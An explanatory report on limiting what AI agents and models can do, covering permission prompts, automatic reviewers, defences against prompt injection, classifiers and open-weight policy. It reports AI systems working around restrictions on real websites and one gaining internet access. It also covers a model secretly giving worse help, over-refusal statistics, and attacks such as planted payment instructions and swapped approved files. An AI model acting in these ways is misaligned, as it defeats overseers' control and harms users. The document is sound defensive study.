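*Containment Verification* (2026) applies the same skill to AI agents without proving anything about the AI model. It verifies the software that carries out an agent's actions, and assumes the model might request any action. If the proof succeeds, the software keeps the agent within its boundary even if the model is malicious or confused. The method was applied to PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework for building agents, and larger frameworks would need longer proofs. The guarantee also covers only the boundary someone has written down. If the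 boundary allows the accountant's agent to email her clients, the agent could still send them the wrong bill.

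## Do AI agents stay useful when their actions need approval?

Even with perfect enforcement, someone has to decide what an AI agent may do. Many agents leave this to the user and ask before each risky action. People soon approve almost everything, so asking them takes a lot of time and stops few mistakes. A second model can review the actions with far fewer interruptions, but it misses some dangerous actions. Fixed rules stop nearly all the attacks in some published tests, but agents that follow them finish fewer tasks, especially tasks the rules' authors didn't prepare for.

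### Why an agent is harder to restrict than an app

A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can read the code to see why it needs them. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent has no fixed program and no developer who can list its permissions in advance. One model can attempt any task a user describes, so nobody knows which permissions it needs until the user describes one.

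One example is an agent working on GitLab, a website where programmers track problems in their software. The user asks it to post a comment on issue 745 saying the work is done. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent should be able only to open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which doesn't require posting anything but may require reading other pages. Restarting the agent with new permissions would be safe, but the agent would forget what it had learned. If it keeps its memory, text that strangers wrote on the site could influence which new permissions it gets.

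The agent can't ignore all instructions from outside, because some are useful. Issue 745 may refer to another issue that the agent should read too, and a tool's manual is outside text that tells the agent what to do. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to web pages that load code from other sites. A browser can identify the address a script came from and confine the script, but an agent often can't establish who wrote an instruction and has no equally dependable sandbox for instructions.

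Deciding which kind of action a rule should mention is also hard. Some agents operate a browser through clicks and keystrokes, and permission to click at a certain point on the screen means little. ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites, which show whether a click posts a comment or deletes a project.

### How agents ask for permission

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 designs that let each user set an agent's permissions. The designs offer several ways to state a rule:

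| What the user provides | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language | "Only airlines may see my passport number" | A model may misinterpret it |
| A choice from a menu | Always, once or never | The menu can't express most rules |
| Structured rules | Which tools the agent may use, and with which values | The user has to learn a format |
| Labels | "Private" or "public" | Users often can't label outside data or tools |
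| A program | Anything a programmer can write | Few users can write one |
| Nothing | A model predicts the permissions from the request | The user may not know what it predicted |

Michael and Roesner looked for designs that require little work from the user, state rules with formal precision, and enforce them without relying on a model's judgement. Every design had at least one of these qualities, but none had all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

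Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The agents mostly either asked for approval constantly or let a model decide without explaining how. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and offered no way to give it in advance. In its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions, and the agent opened Gmail freely. Claude created an email draft without asking, even with its "Needs approval" setting on. The companies change these products often, so these details may be out of date.

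### What approval costs in a long task

Suppose an accountant asks an agent to reconcile a year of invoices, and it requests approval 200 times. If each request takes her 20 seconds, she spends about 67 minutes on approvals. She also has to stay nearby, because the agent waits for her answer to each request.

An automatic rule takes none of her time but may block harmless actions. If it wrongly blocks a share *p* of them, and each error is independent of the others, a task with *n* harmless actions has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of finishing without a wrong block:

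| Share of harmless actions blocked | 10-step tasks finished untouched | 100-step tasks | 1,000-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.4% | 96% | 67% | 2% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |

A rule that is right 99% of the time would therefore interrupt almost two thirds of 100-step tasks. Missed dangers add up in the same way, as they did for the robot that kept returning to the slippery cell.

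An agent may still finish a task after an action is wrongly blocked. If it finds another way nine times out of ten, wrongly blocking 1% of steps stops only about 10% of 100-step tasks. Errors also tend to cluster in particular tasks. A rule that forbids access to a folder interrupts every task that needs it and no others, so more tasks finish uninterrupted than if the errors were independent, but the tasks that need the folder may be impossible.

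### How people answer the prompts

The best figures on approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Users approved 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they were willing to refuse when the decision was larger.

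Anthropic tested people's attention to permission prompts. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study, and partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the text of the prompt had been changed. The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

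Anthropic compared people with its own product, and the testers worked on code that wasn't theirs. Developers may check a command more carefully when it could delete their own work, so 13.6% could underestimate the rate in real use. The decline over a session is stronger evidence because it comes from comparing testers with other testers. It also suggests that each unnecessary prompt makes the necessary ones less effective.

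A sandbox can remove many of the unnecessary prompts. Anthropic added one to Claude Code in October 2025 (*Beyond permission prompts*, 2025). The agent can run commands freely within certain folders and contact certain websites, and the user is notified only when it tries to go further. An unofficial summary, *claude code sandboxing*, reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal tests. The same reduction would cut the accountant's 200 requests to 32 and her 67 minutes to about 11. But someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and Anthropic acknowledges that anything requiring network or host access breaks the isolation.

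### Letting a model review the actions

In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic describes how it works:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can usually undo.
2. A model checks every other action and gives a quick yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
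3. If the answer is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning at length.
4. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain injected instructions.

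In Anthropic's figures, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Adding the second look cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of missed cases to 17%. At the 8.5% rate, practically no 100-step task would finish without a harmless action being blocked, so a long-running agent needs something like the second look. The 17% comes from just 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

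In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change to shared code hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the code's history. Knowing more about dangerous commands wouldn't fix this, because the reviewer doesn't know what the user meant.

An independent stress test of an earlier version of auto mode found many more errors. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 115 of 142 risky actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%). The 128 scenarios covered jobs such as cleaning up old code branches, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage could follow. Some risky actions never reached the reviewing model, but it also missed 70% of those that did. The test concentrated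 on the reviewer's known weakness, so 81% isn't a good estimate for everyday work. The results do suggest that a reviewer's accuracy depends heavily on how clearly people say what they want.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference. Anthropic also found that business customers using auto mode completed about 25% more proposed code changes, but auto mode may not account for all of that difference either. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

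In a third evaluation, the company Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each on agents working in auto mode. None succeeded against three recent Claude models. But even with all approval switched off, such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the result reflects the models' own resistance much more than the reviewer's.

### Keeping the plan away from untrusted text

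Christodorescu and colleagues object to relying on any reviewer of this kind, because an attacker can search for the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate model gets wrong. They favour enforcing rules outside the model. One of the best-known designs, CaMeL, prevents untrusted text from influencing the agent's plan. Suppose the accountant asks for a supplier's invoice to go to account B, and the invoice contains a planted instruction to pay account C. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

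1. A planning model sees only the accountant's request. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, reads the amount due and pays that amount to account B.
2. A second model reads the invoice. It has no tools and can only report the amount.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each value came from and checks the rules before sending any money.

The planning model never sees the planted instruction, so the instruction can't change the recipient. It could still make the second model report the wrong amount, so a sensible rule might require the accountant to confirm large payments.

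Tracking where values came from also makes information-flow rules possible. In a simple version, data and tools carry labels, and the software blocks private data from being sent to a public tool. This is less restrictive than Schneider's automaton, which forbids all sending after any reading, because it still allows messages that contain nothing private. But the software has to track what went into each message. Anything a language model writes after reading a private file might depend on that file, which is a good reason to let ordinary software handle the values instead.

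Someone must also choose the rules. Michael and Roesner note that in CaMeL and a related design called FIDES, the designer sets them for everyone. A later system, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and lets users override the default rules, but on every request it asks whether they want to, which brings back the prompts.

The larger limitation is that the planning model has to write its program before anyone reads the email. It can't do that if the accountant writes "do what the client's email asks", because the steps depend on the email. Letting the email supply the plan would remove the protection. Many people want an agent for this kind of open-ended request.

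### Giving the agent privileges for one task

A less rigid approach lets the agent change its plan but gives it only the permissions its current task needs. Progent does this with rules that limit which tools the agent can use and what values it can pass to them. For the invoice, a rule might allow one payment of up to £500 to account B. When the rules change, Progent uses a mathematical solver to check whether the new ones allow more or less.

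*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also considers the context of each action. Before the agent acts, a language model fills in a fixed set of facts, such as whether the recipient's name came from the user or from an untrusted email. Ordinary software then applies rules to those facts. GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds, a solver searched them for gaps, and people reviewed them. The solver can prove that the rules never permit certain combinations of facts, but the model that fills in the facts may still get one wrong.

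Zhang and colleagues compared ActGov with other defences on two benchmarks. AgentDojo contains office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with attacks hidden in the emails and web pages that the agent reads. AgentDyn has longer tasks in which the agent must follow some legitimate instructions from third parties. The table gives the results for agents running the model DeepSeek-v4-pro. DRIFT, one of the other defences, tries to remove injected instructions from the text the agent reads, and also checks the agent's later actions.

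| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed without an attack | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| DRIFT | 79.6% | 6.3% | 30.0% | 3.9% |
| CaMeL | 20.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The CaMeL figures may be too low, because Zhang and colleagues had to adapt CaMeL to their test set-up and were promoting a rival. But we'd expect a system that plans before it reads to score poorly on AgentDyn. ACE, which also requires an abstract plan first, completed none of those tasks either. The tables don't show how much results vary between repeated runs, so small differences between defences may be due to chance.

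Whether ActGov's protection is worth the extra unfinished tasks depends on how often attacks occur. If one AgentDyn task in 100 contained an attack, ActGov would prevent about eight successful attacks over 10,000 tasks and leave roughly 1,700 more tasks unfinished. It would then be worth using only if a successful attack did more damage than about 210 completed tasks are worth. The theft of a client database might easily do that much damage, but a spoiled restaurant booking wouldn't.

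Agents completed far fewer tasks when Zhang and colleagues applied ActGov's rules to unfamiliar tasks. With rules developed on AgentDojo, agents completed 10% of AgentDyn tasks, compared with 60% under rules developed for AgentDyn. Completion on AgentDojo fell from 75.5% to 22.4% when the rules came from AgentDyn. No attacks succeeded in either case, because ActGov blocked most actions its rules didn't cover. The drop in completion is a serious weakness in a defence for general-purpose agents, whose main attraction is that they can do unfamiliar tasks.

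Writing new rules for each area of work would help, and models can write some of them. When DeepSeek-v4-pro wrote the AgentDyn rules from half the usual training examples and without human review, agents completed 53% of tasks. With a quarter of the examples, they completed 50%. Rules written by two weaker models reduced completion to about 30%.

### Four roles for each action

Companies often require one employee to propose a payment and another to approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that run commands on a computer. A planner proposes an action, a gate checks it against fixed rules, an executor carries it out, and an auditor later reviews the record. Each approval applies only to the exact file the gate checked and works only once.

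Jing added both conditions after tests showed they were needed. In an early version, the agent could get approval for a harmless file, replace its contents and then run it. Two of seven attacks of this kind deleted a decoy file. A later version let the agent reuse an old approval. Human approvers face the same problem if the command they see can change before it runs.

Jing tested the design on 313 cases, including 54 ordinary operations and 117 working attempts to disguise a forbidden action:

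| Set-up | Ordinary operations that succeeded | Disguised actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100% | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 100% | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 100% | 30.8% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 88.9% | 7.7% |

The sandbox accounted for all of the final improvement and all six refused operations. The refusals happened because the gate and the sandbox had different lists of folders where the agent could write. They were therefore predictable, and an administrator could probably prevent most of them by making the lists match.

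The 7.7% comes partly from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 disguised commands on the real system, five of the 66 that could test the sandbox took effect (7.6%), but they weren't the five the simulation had predicted. One deleted a file on a different disk, where the sandbox didn't restrict deletions. Jing designed both the system and the benchmark, so other people's attacks might succeed more often.

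Jing also tested three leading models without a gate, instructing them to require approval for anything dangerous. Each model judged 150 cases five times. Together they permitted 78% of dangerous operations, and a model gave the same answer all five times in only 49% to 71% of cases, even on the setting meant to minimise randomness, so a single test of a model's judgement can be misleading. The 78% includes requests for confirmation, which Jing counted as permission on the assumption that the agent might approve its own request. A careful person would have refused some of those requests, though someone who approves 97% of prompts might not have refused many.

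### Choosing between two attempts

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PROVISO* that earlier defences lose usefulness because they can only permit or block an action. Their system, PROVISO, compares the proposed action with an alternative, which may be a refusal or another way of doing the task. It learns from past outcomes which choice is likely to be both safe and useful. Yan and colleagues tested it on four kinds of security problem, and no rival beat it on both safety and usefulness in any of them.

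On AgentDojo, PROVISO completed 87.6% of tasks when there was no attack and let 0.28% of attacks succeed. SecAlign, which trains the model to resist injected instructions, completed 88.7% but let 3.46% of attacks succeed. DRIFT completed 84.5% and let about the same share of attacks succeed as PROVISO. The comparison includes neither CaMeL nor an undefended agent, so it doesn't show how much usefulness an agent loses by using PROVISO.

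PROVISO also had several advantages in this test. It chose between two complete attempts at each task, one by an agent that marks outside text as untrusted and the other by DRIFT. Always choosing the first agent's attempt would have completed the task and defeated the attack in 2,066 of 2,516 cases, and always choosing DRIFT's would have done so in 2,034. PROVISO did so in 2,147, so choosing between attempts added about three percentage points but required running every task twice. Both attempts also have to run in a copy of the real environment, which is possible to create for a simulated bank but difficult for a negotiation by email.

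Yan and colleagues trained PROVISO separately for each benchmark but used the rival defences as released. They didn't test attacks designed to fool PROVISO. Results also depend a lot on the set-up. DRIFT completed 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks in Yan and colleagues' tests, but between 35% and 80% in Zhang and colleagues' tests, depending on the model.

Evidence that PROVISO benefits from knowing where text came from is also mixed. In a test on malicious add-ons for agents, removing the labels that distinguish trusted from outside text made almost no difference to its score. Its results were fairly stable, though, with twenty separately trained versions scoring between 98.1 and 99.1 out of 100 at identifying unsafe tool calls. The main version wrongly blocked five of 367 harmless calls, or 1.4%. At that rate, if errors were independent and each call were one step, only about a quarter of 100-step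 tasks would finish without a wrongly blocked call.

The strongest evidence that PROVISO can add safety without reducing usefulness comes from a test that did include an unguarded agent. The agent received 300 harmful requests and 80 harmless ones. PROVISO reduced its average risk score from 30.8 to 0.7, and the agent completed 48 of the harmless tasks with or without PROVISO. The result may not carry over to prompt injection, because sorting whole requests before work begins is probably easier than spotting an injection halfway through a task.

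### What people and AI companies do in practice

Many people turn off approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all permission checks disabled, and 62% of users have either disabled them at some point or told Claude not to ask again about commands. Nearly half of active command-line users have written their own rules to allow certain commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, so it can write a program to do almost anything, including what another rule forbids.

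These figures change the comparison between strict and lenient systems, because a prompt for every command doesn't protect users who have switched the prompts off. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant requests were leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. About 10% of its sessions then included at least one blocked action. For those engineers, the reviewer with a 17% miss rate may have been safer than no checks, even if a careful person would have done better.

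People also extend their agents with instructions written by strangers. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has a collection of add-ons called ClawHub, and Anthropic's agents can use similar packages called Skills. Like other forms of pre-approval, scanning add-ons before installation can flag harmless ones and miss malicious ones. In Yan and colleagues' tests on 1,650 packages, one scanner caught all 150 malicious packages but flagged 8.3% of the harmless ones. Another flagged 1.3% of the harmless packages but missed more than a third of the malicious ones.

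AI companies have increasingly restricted what their own agents can reach. Anthropic's engineers write that they have worked more on sandboxes and similar limits than on supervising individual actions, although many of their most surprising security failures involved those limits. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection, a change it made after one of its research models gained limited internet access.

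Both companies removed a capability completely in these settings, which suggests they didn't trust approval or monitoring to be enough there. The loss is probably tolerable because a lab can often build a copy of a website for a test, whereas a customer who asks an agent to book a flight needs the airline's real website.

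## What is lost when an AI model's abilities are restricted?

Limits on an agent's tools don't stop a model from explaining, in an ordinary chat, how to break into a server. Developers therefore also restrict which requests their models will help with. When the forbidden subject is narrow, ordinary users may lose very little. They lose much more in fields such as biology and computer security, where harmless and harmful work require the same skills.

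| Restriction | How it works | Harmless uses it tends to block |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Training teaches the model to decline some requests | Questions that merely sound dangerous |
| Classifier | A separate AI system checks requests and answers, then blocks them or sends them to a weaker model | Work close to a forbidden subject |
| Removal from training | The developer deletes material on a subject before training | Any work that needs the subject, whoever is doing it |
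| Vetted access | Only approved people can use the less restricted model | Work by people who lack credentials |

### Refusals learned in training

A developer can teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. The model may learn from these examples to react to a request's wording instead of its purpose. It may then refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, which includes 250 harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, refused 38% of these questions outright, while GPT-4 refused about 6%.

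A larger test from 2024, OR-Bench, compared models from several companies. Models that refused toxic requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, with a rank correlation close to 0.9. This suggests that many developers were making models more cautious in general without making them much better at telling the two apart. Both tests used deliberately awkward questions and models that are now old, so they don't show how often people get mistaken refusals today.

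Trained refusals are also fairly easy to get around. Attackers use jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safeguards, and anyone with a model's weights can train the refusals away.

### A second system that checks each conversation

Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. They are based on a written list of rules, the "constitution", which permits a recipe for mustard, for example, but forbids one for mustard gas. A language model wrote examples of permitted and forbidden conversations, and Anthropic trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it before it is finished.

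A prototype withstood over 3,000 hours of attempts to find a *universal* jailbreak, one that works on nearly any forbidden question. But it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic then tested an improved version on 10,000 machine-written attacks, and the share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. This version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to computing costs. Four people still got through all eight levels of a public challenge in February 2025.

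A version from January 2026 added only about 1% to the compute required and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. A check that uses little compute, based partly on the model's internal activity, screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more, much like the second check in Claude Code's auto mode. This classifier evaluates the request and the answer together, which helps against attackers who split a dangerous answer into innocent-looking pieces.

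Even a low rate of mistaken refusals matters because attacks are rare. Suppose a million conversations include 100 attacks, and the classifiers stop 95 of them. At the 2025 rate, they would also refuse about 3,800 harmless conversations, or 40 for each attack they stopped. At the 2026 rate, they would refuse about 500, or about five for each attack stopped. Many developers would accept those refusals to keep people from making chemical weapons, but the figures come from classifiers that covered a narrow subject, and Anthropic has since used much broader ones.

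### Sending risky questions to a weaker model

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those requests instead, and the user received a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

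Some users are much further from the average than others. Anthropic's later *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable launched with almost all biology questions blocked, so a biologist would have seen the notice constantly, while an accountant might never see it. The News International published *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) the day after the launch.

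A rerouted user loses more when the weaker model is much worse at the task. A pupil who asks how cells divide loses almost nothing, but a researcher looking for new ideas may lose a lot. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Claude Mythos 5 to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable, with fewer safeguards. Rerouted users therefore lose the most on difficult work, where a stronger model would also most help someone trying to do harm.

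Anthropic told frustrated biologists that helpful and harmful requests can look alike. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom. The company also argued that a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable by weeks or months for everyone.

In August, after two months of work, Anthropic released a classifier with rewritten rules, which reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85% in its tests. Most of that rerouting at launch was therefore avoidable. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Anthropic still considered Fable unusable for professional biology research. Better classifiers may help less with these subjects, because the same answer can help a vaccine developer or an attacker.

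Computer security has the same difficulty, because a defender may need a working attack to check that a repair has closed a hole, and an attacker would ask for the same program. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns people doing even routine security work to expect frequent rerouting to a weaker model. It also says the classifiers check files and search results, so a toxicology report in a user's folder could trigger a switch while the user is asking about something else. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back.

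Anthropic's tests suggested that users got strong protection in return. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to Fable and Mythos to comply with a US government directive. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a jailbreak technique prompted the directive. Fable was back by 1 July with a classifier that blocked this technique "in over 99% of cases". Every user lost access to the whole model for those weeks because someone had found one way around its safeguards, which is a good argument for launching with cautious safeguards.

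Stronger models may also need wider safety margins. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model's hacking skills had improved. The new safeguards wrongly rejected fewer requests than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5.

### A restriction that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also had a restriction on people building large language models. When it detected such work, it gave deliberately less effective help without telling the user, rather than refusing or switching models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Silicon Canals.

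Fortune (2026) reported that AI researchers objected within hours and Anthropic abandoned the secrecy. The small percentage understates the harm. A researcher who gets poor help and doesn't know why may blame the model or drop a good idea because the experiment failed. People who are never affected also have to wonder whether each bad answer was deliberate.

In an apology that thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic explained that a hidden safeguard can be narrower because attackers don't learn how to avoid it. Making it visible would therefore mean more false rejections for a while. Anthropic still concluded that users should know about the safeguards. Visible safeguards also make mistakes easier to correct, because people can report a false rejection only if they notice it.

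Even visible restrictions make a model harder to assess. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes several independent organisations that couldn't fully test Fable because it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic had started keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days to look for misuse. Customers with confidential work must also decide whether to send it to Fable on those terms.

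### Removing hacking from the training material

Classifiers run on the developer's own computers, so they can't protect an open-weight model that people download and run themselves. The Chinese company Moonshot AI therefore tried to weaken the hacking skills of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it in 2026.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot had noticed these skills growing steadily as it trained the model more. Moonshot traced the growth to security material in the general training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning, and removed both while keeping the ordinary programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

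Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version Moonshot trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3%. Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 points, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the increase. Each model had three attempts per task, which hides some of the effect. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%.

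One explanation is that hacking draws mostly on general programming skill. Someone who can read unfamiliar code closely enough to repair a subtle fault can often work out how to exploit it. Another is that Moonshot's filter missed a lot of security material, which is easy to do when ordinary bug reports describe security flaws. The test results fit both explanations. A better filter would solve the problem if the first one missed material, but if hacking depends mostly on general skill, removing the ability would also make the model a worse programmer.

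K3 offers some evidence that a model can have strong general skills without being equally good at hacking. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that British and American government testers scored K3 at 32.2% overall for cyberattack ability, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading US models. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain this. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's answers, and Fable's classifiers would have kept most hacking out of those answers. If so, the gap was temporary, because further training produced K3.1 Pro, which no longer had it.

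The model still seems useful to programmers after the removal. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just below the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Measuring any loss in coding ability would require the coding score of the version without the removal, but Moonshot's published comparison, as Maier describes it, covers only hacking.

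*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would extend what any model could do in cyberattacks. By Moonshot's count, a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek already scored 85.7%, so an attacker Kimi couldn't help could use that model instead. Moonshot also argued that open models help organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. Removing hacking ability makes Kimi somewhat worse at that too, and Moonshot can't restore the ability for defenders alone.

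### Why biology may be easier to remove

Removal has worked better in research on biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a list of suspicious terms to find documents that might contain dangerous biology, then a classifier to decide which to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training. The resulting models scored about the same as guessing on some tests of dangerous knowledge, with no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted relearning the missing material during further training on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of text).

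Dangerous biology may be easier to separate because much of it is specialised facts. A model has to read code to become a good programmer, but it doesn't have to read about how to grow a particular virus. However, the same resistance to retraining would make it expensive for a legitimate vaccine laboratory to put the knowledge back.

The result may not hold for today's largest models. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a model with a search tool might look it up. More capable models may also work out facts that were left out of their training data. Anthropic's Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies, even though Anthropic hadn't trained them for this task. Removing facts is likely to limit what a model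 can infer from ordinary biology less than it limits what the model can recall.

### Opening the full model to vetted users

A developer can vet users instead of weakening a model for everyone. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too risky for general release because of its hacking skills. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a limited group of security defenders and companies that maintain critical software, so that they could look for flaws in that software before attackers had a similar model.

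Glasswing members later received Mythos 5, without Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. This approach applies the principle of least privilege to people, giving each group only the dangerous abilities its work needs. It also settles some cases that no classifier can, because a request for a working attack means something different when it comes from the company that wrote the software.

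Vetting shifts false rejections onto people outside the programme. A hospital's security team may qualify easily, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have no employer to vouch for them. Anthropic has gradually widened access. By November 2026, organisations could apply for Mythos through its Cyber and Life Sciences Verification Programs, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But an application suits someone who already has a project to describe, and a biologist who can't try the model is less likely to discover one.

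## Should AI models, training runs and chips need approval before use?

A developer can restrict its own model, as Anthropic did with Fable, but it can't make a rival do the same. Some executives, researchers and legislators therefore want governments to control AI when a developer publishes a model's weights, when it starts a large training run, and when someone sells or uses AI chips. The case for requiring approval is stronger for AI than for phone apps, mainly because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. But approval may delay dangerous abilities by only months if developers in other countries keep publishing, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which training runs are dangerous.

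### The case for open weights

*Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from open-source models, which also come with their training data and code. Most of the models in this dispute, including Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, are only open-weight. Outsiders can still adapt them, just as people could write programs for Windows without seeing its source code.

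Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of what outsiders do with this freedom. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. East African farmers can check a cassava plant for disease with a phone's camera, even without a signal, because the whole model fits on the phone. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has campaigned for open software for decades, so it isn't neutral. Still, Zittrain feared that a gatekeeper would prevent uses like these, and a large AI company would have had little reason to develop them.

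*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists more benefits of open-weight models. An organisation can run one on its own machines without sending data to the developer, and the developer can't change or withdraw it later. Some safety research requires access to the weights. Supporters also argue that a few companies shouldn't decide what everyone else may do with such a powerful technology.

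Mozilla's examples don't require the most capable models, so a rule that covered only the most capable models wouldn't apply to the Māori broadcaster, but it would affect a hospital that wanted a leading model and couldn't send patients' records to another company.

### The case against, and marginal risk

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses all these options when it publishes the weights. Anyone can then copy the model, train away its refusals and run it where nobody can monitor it.

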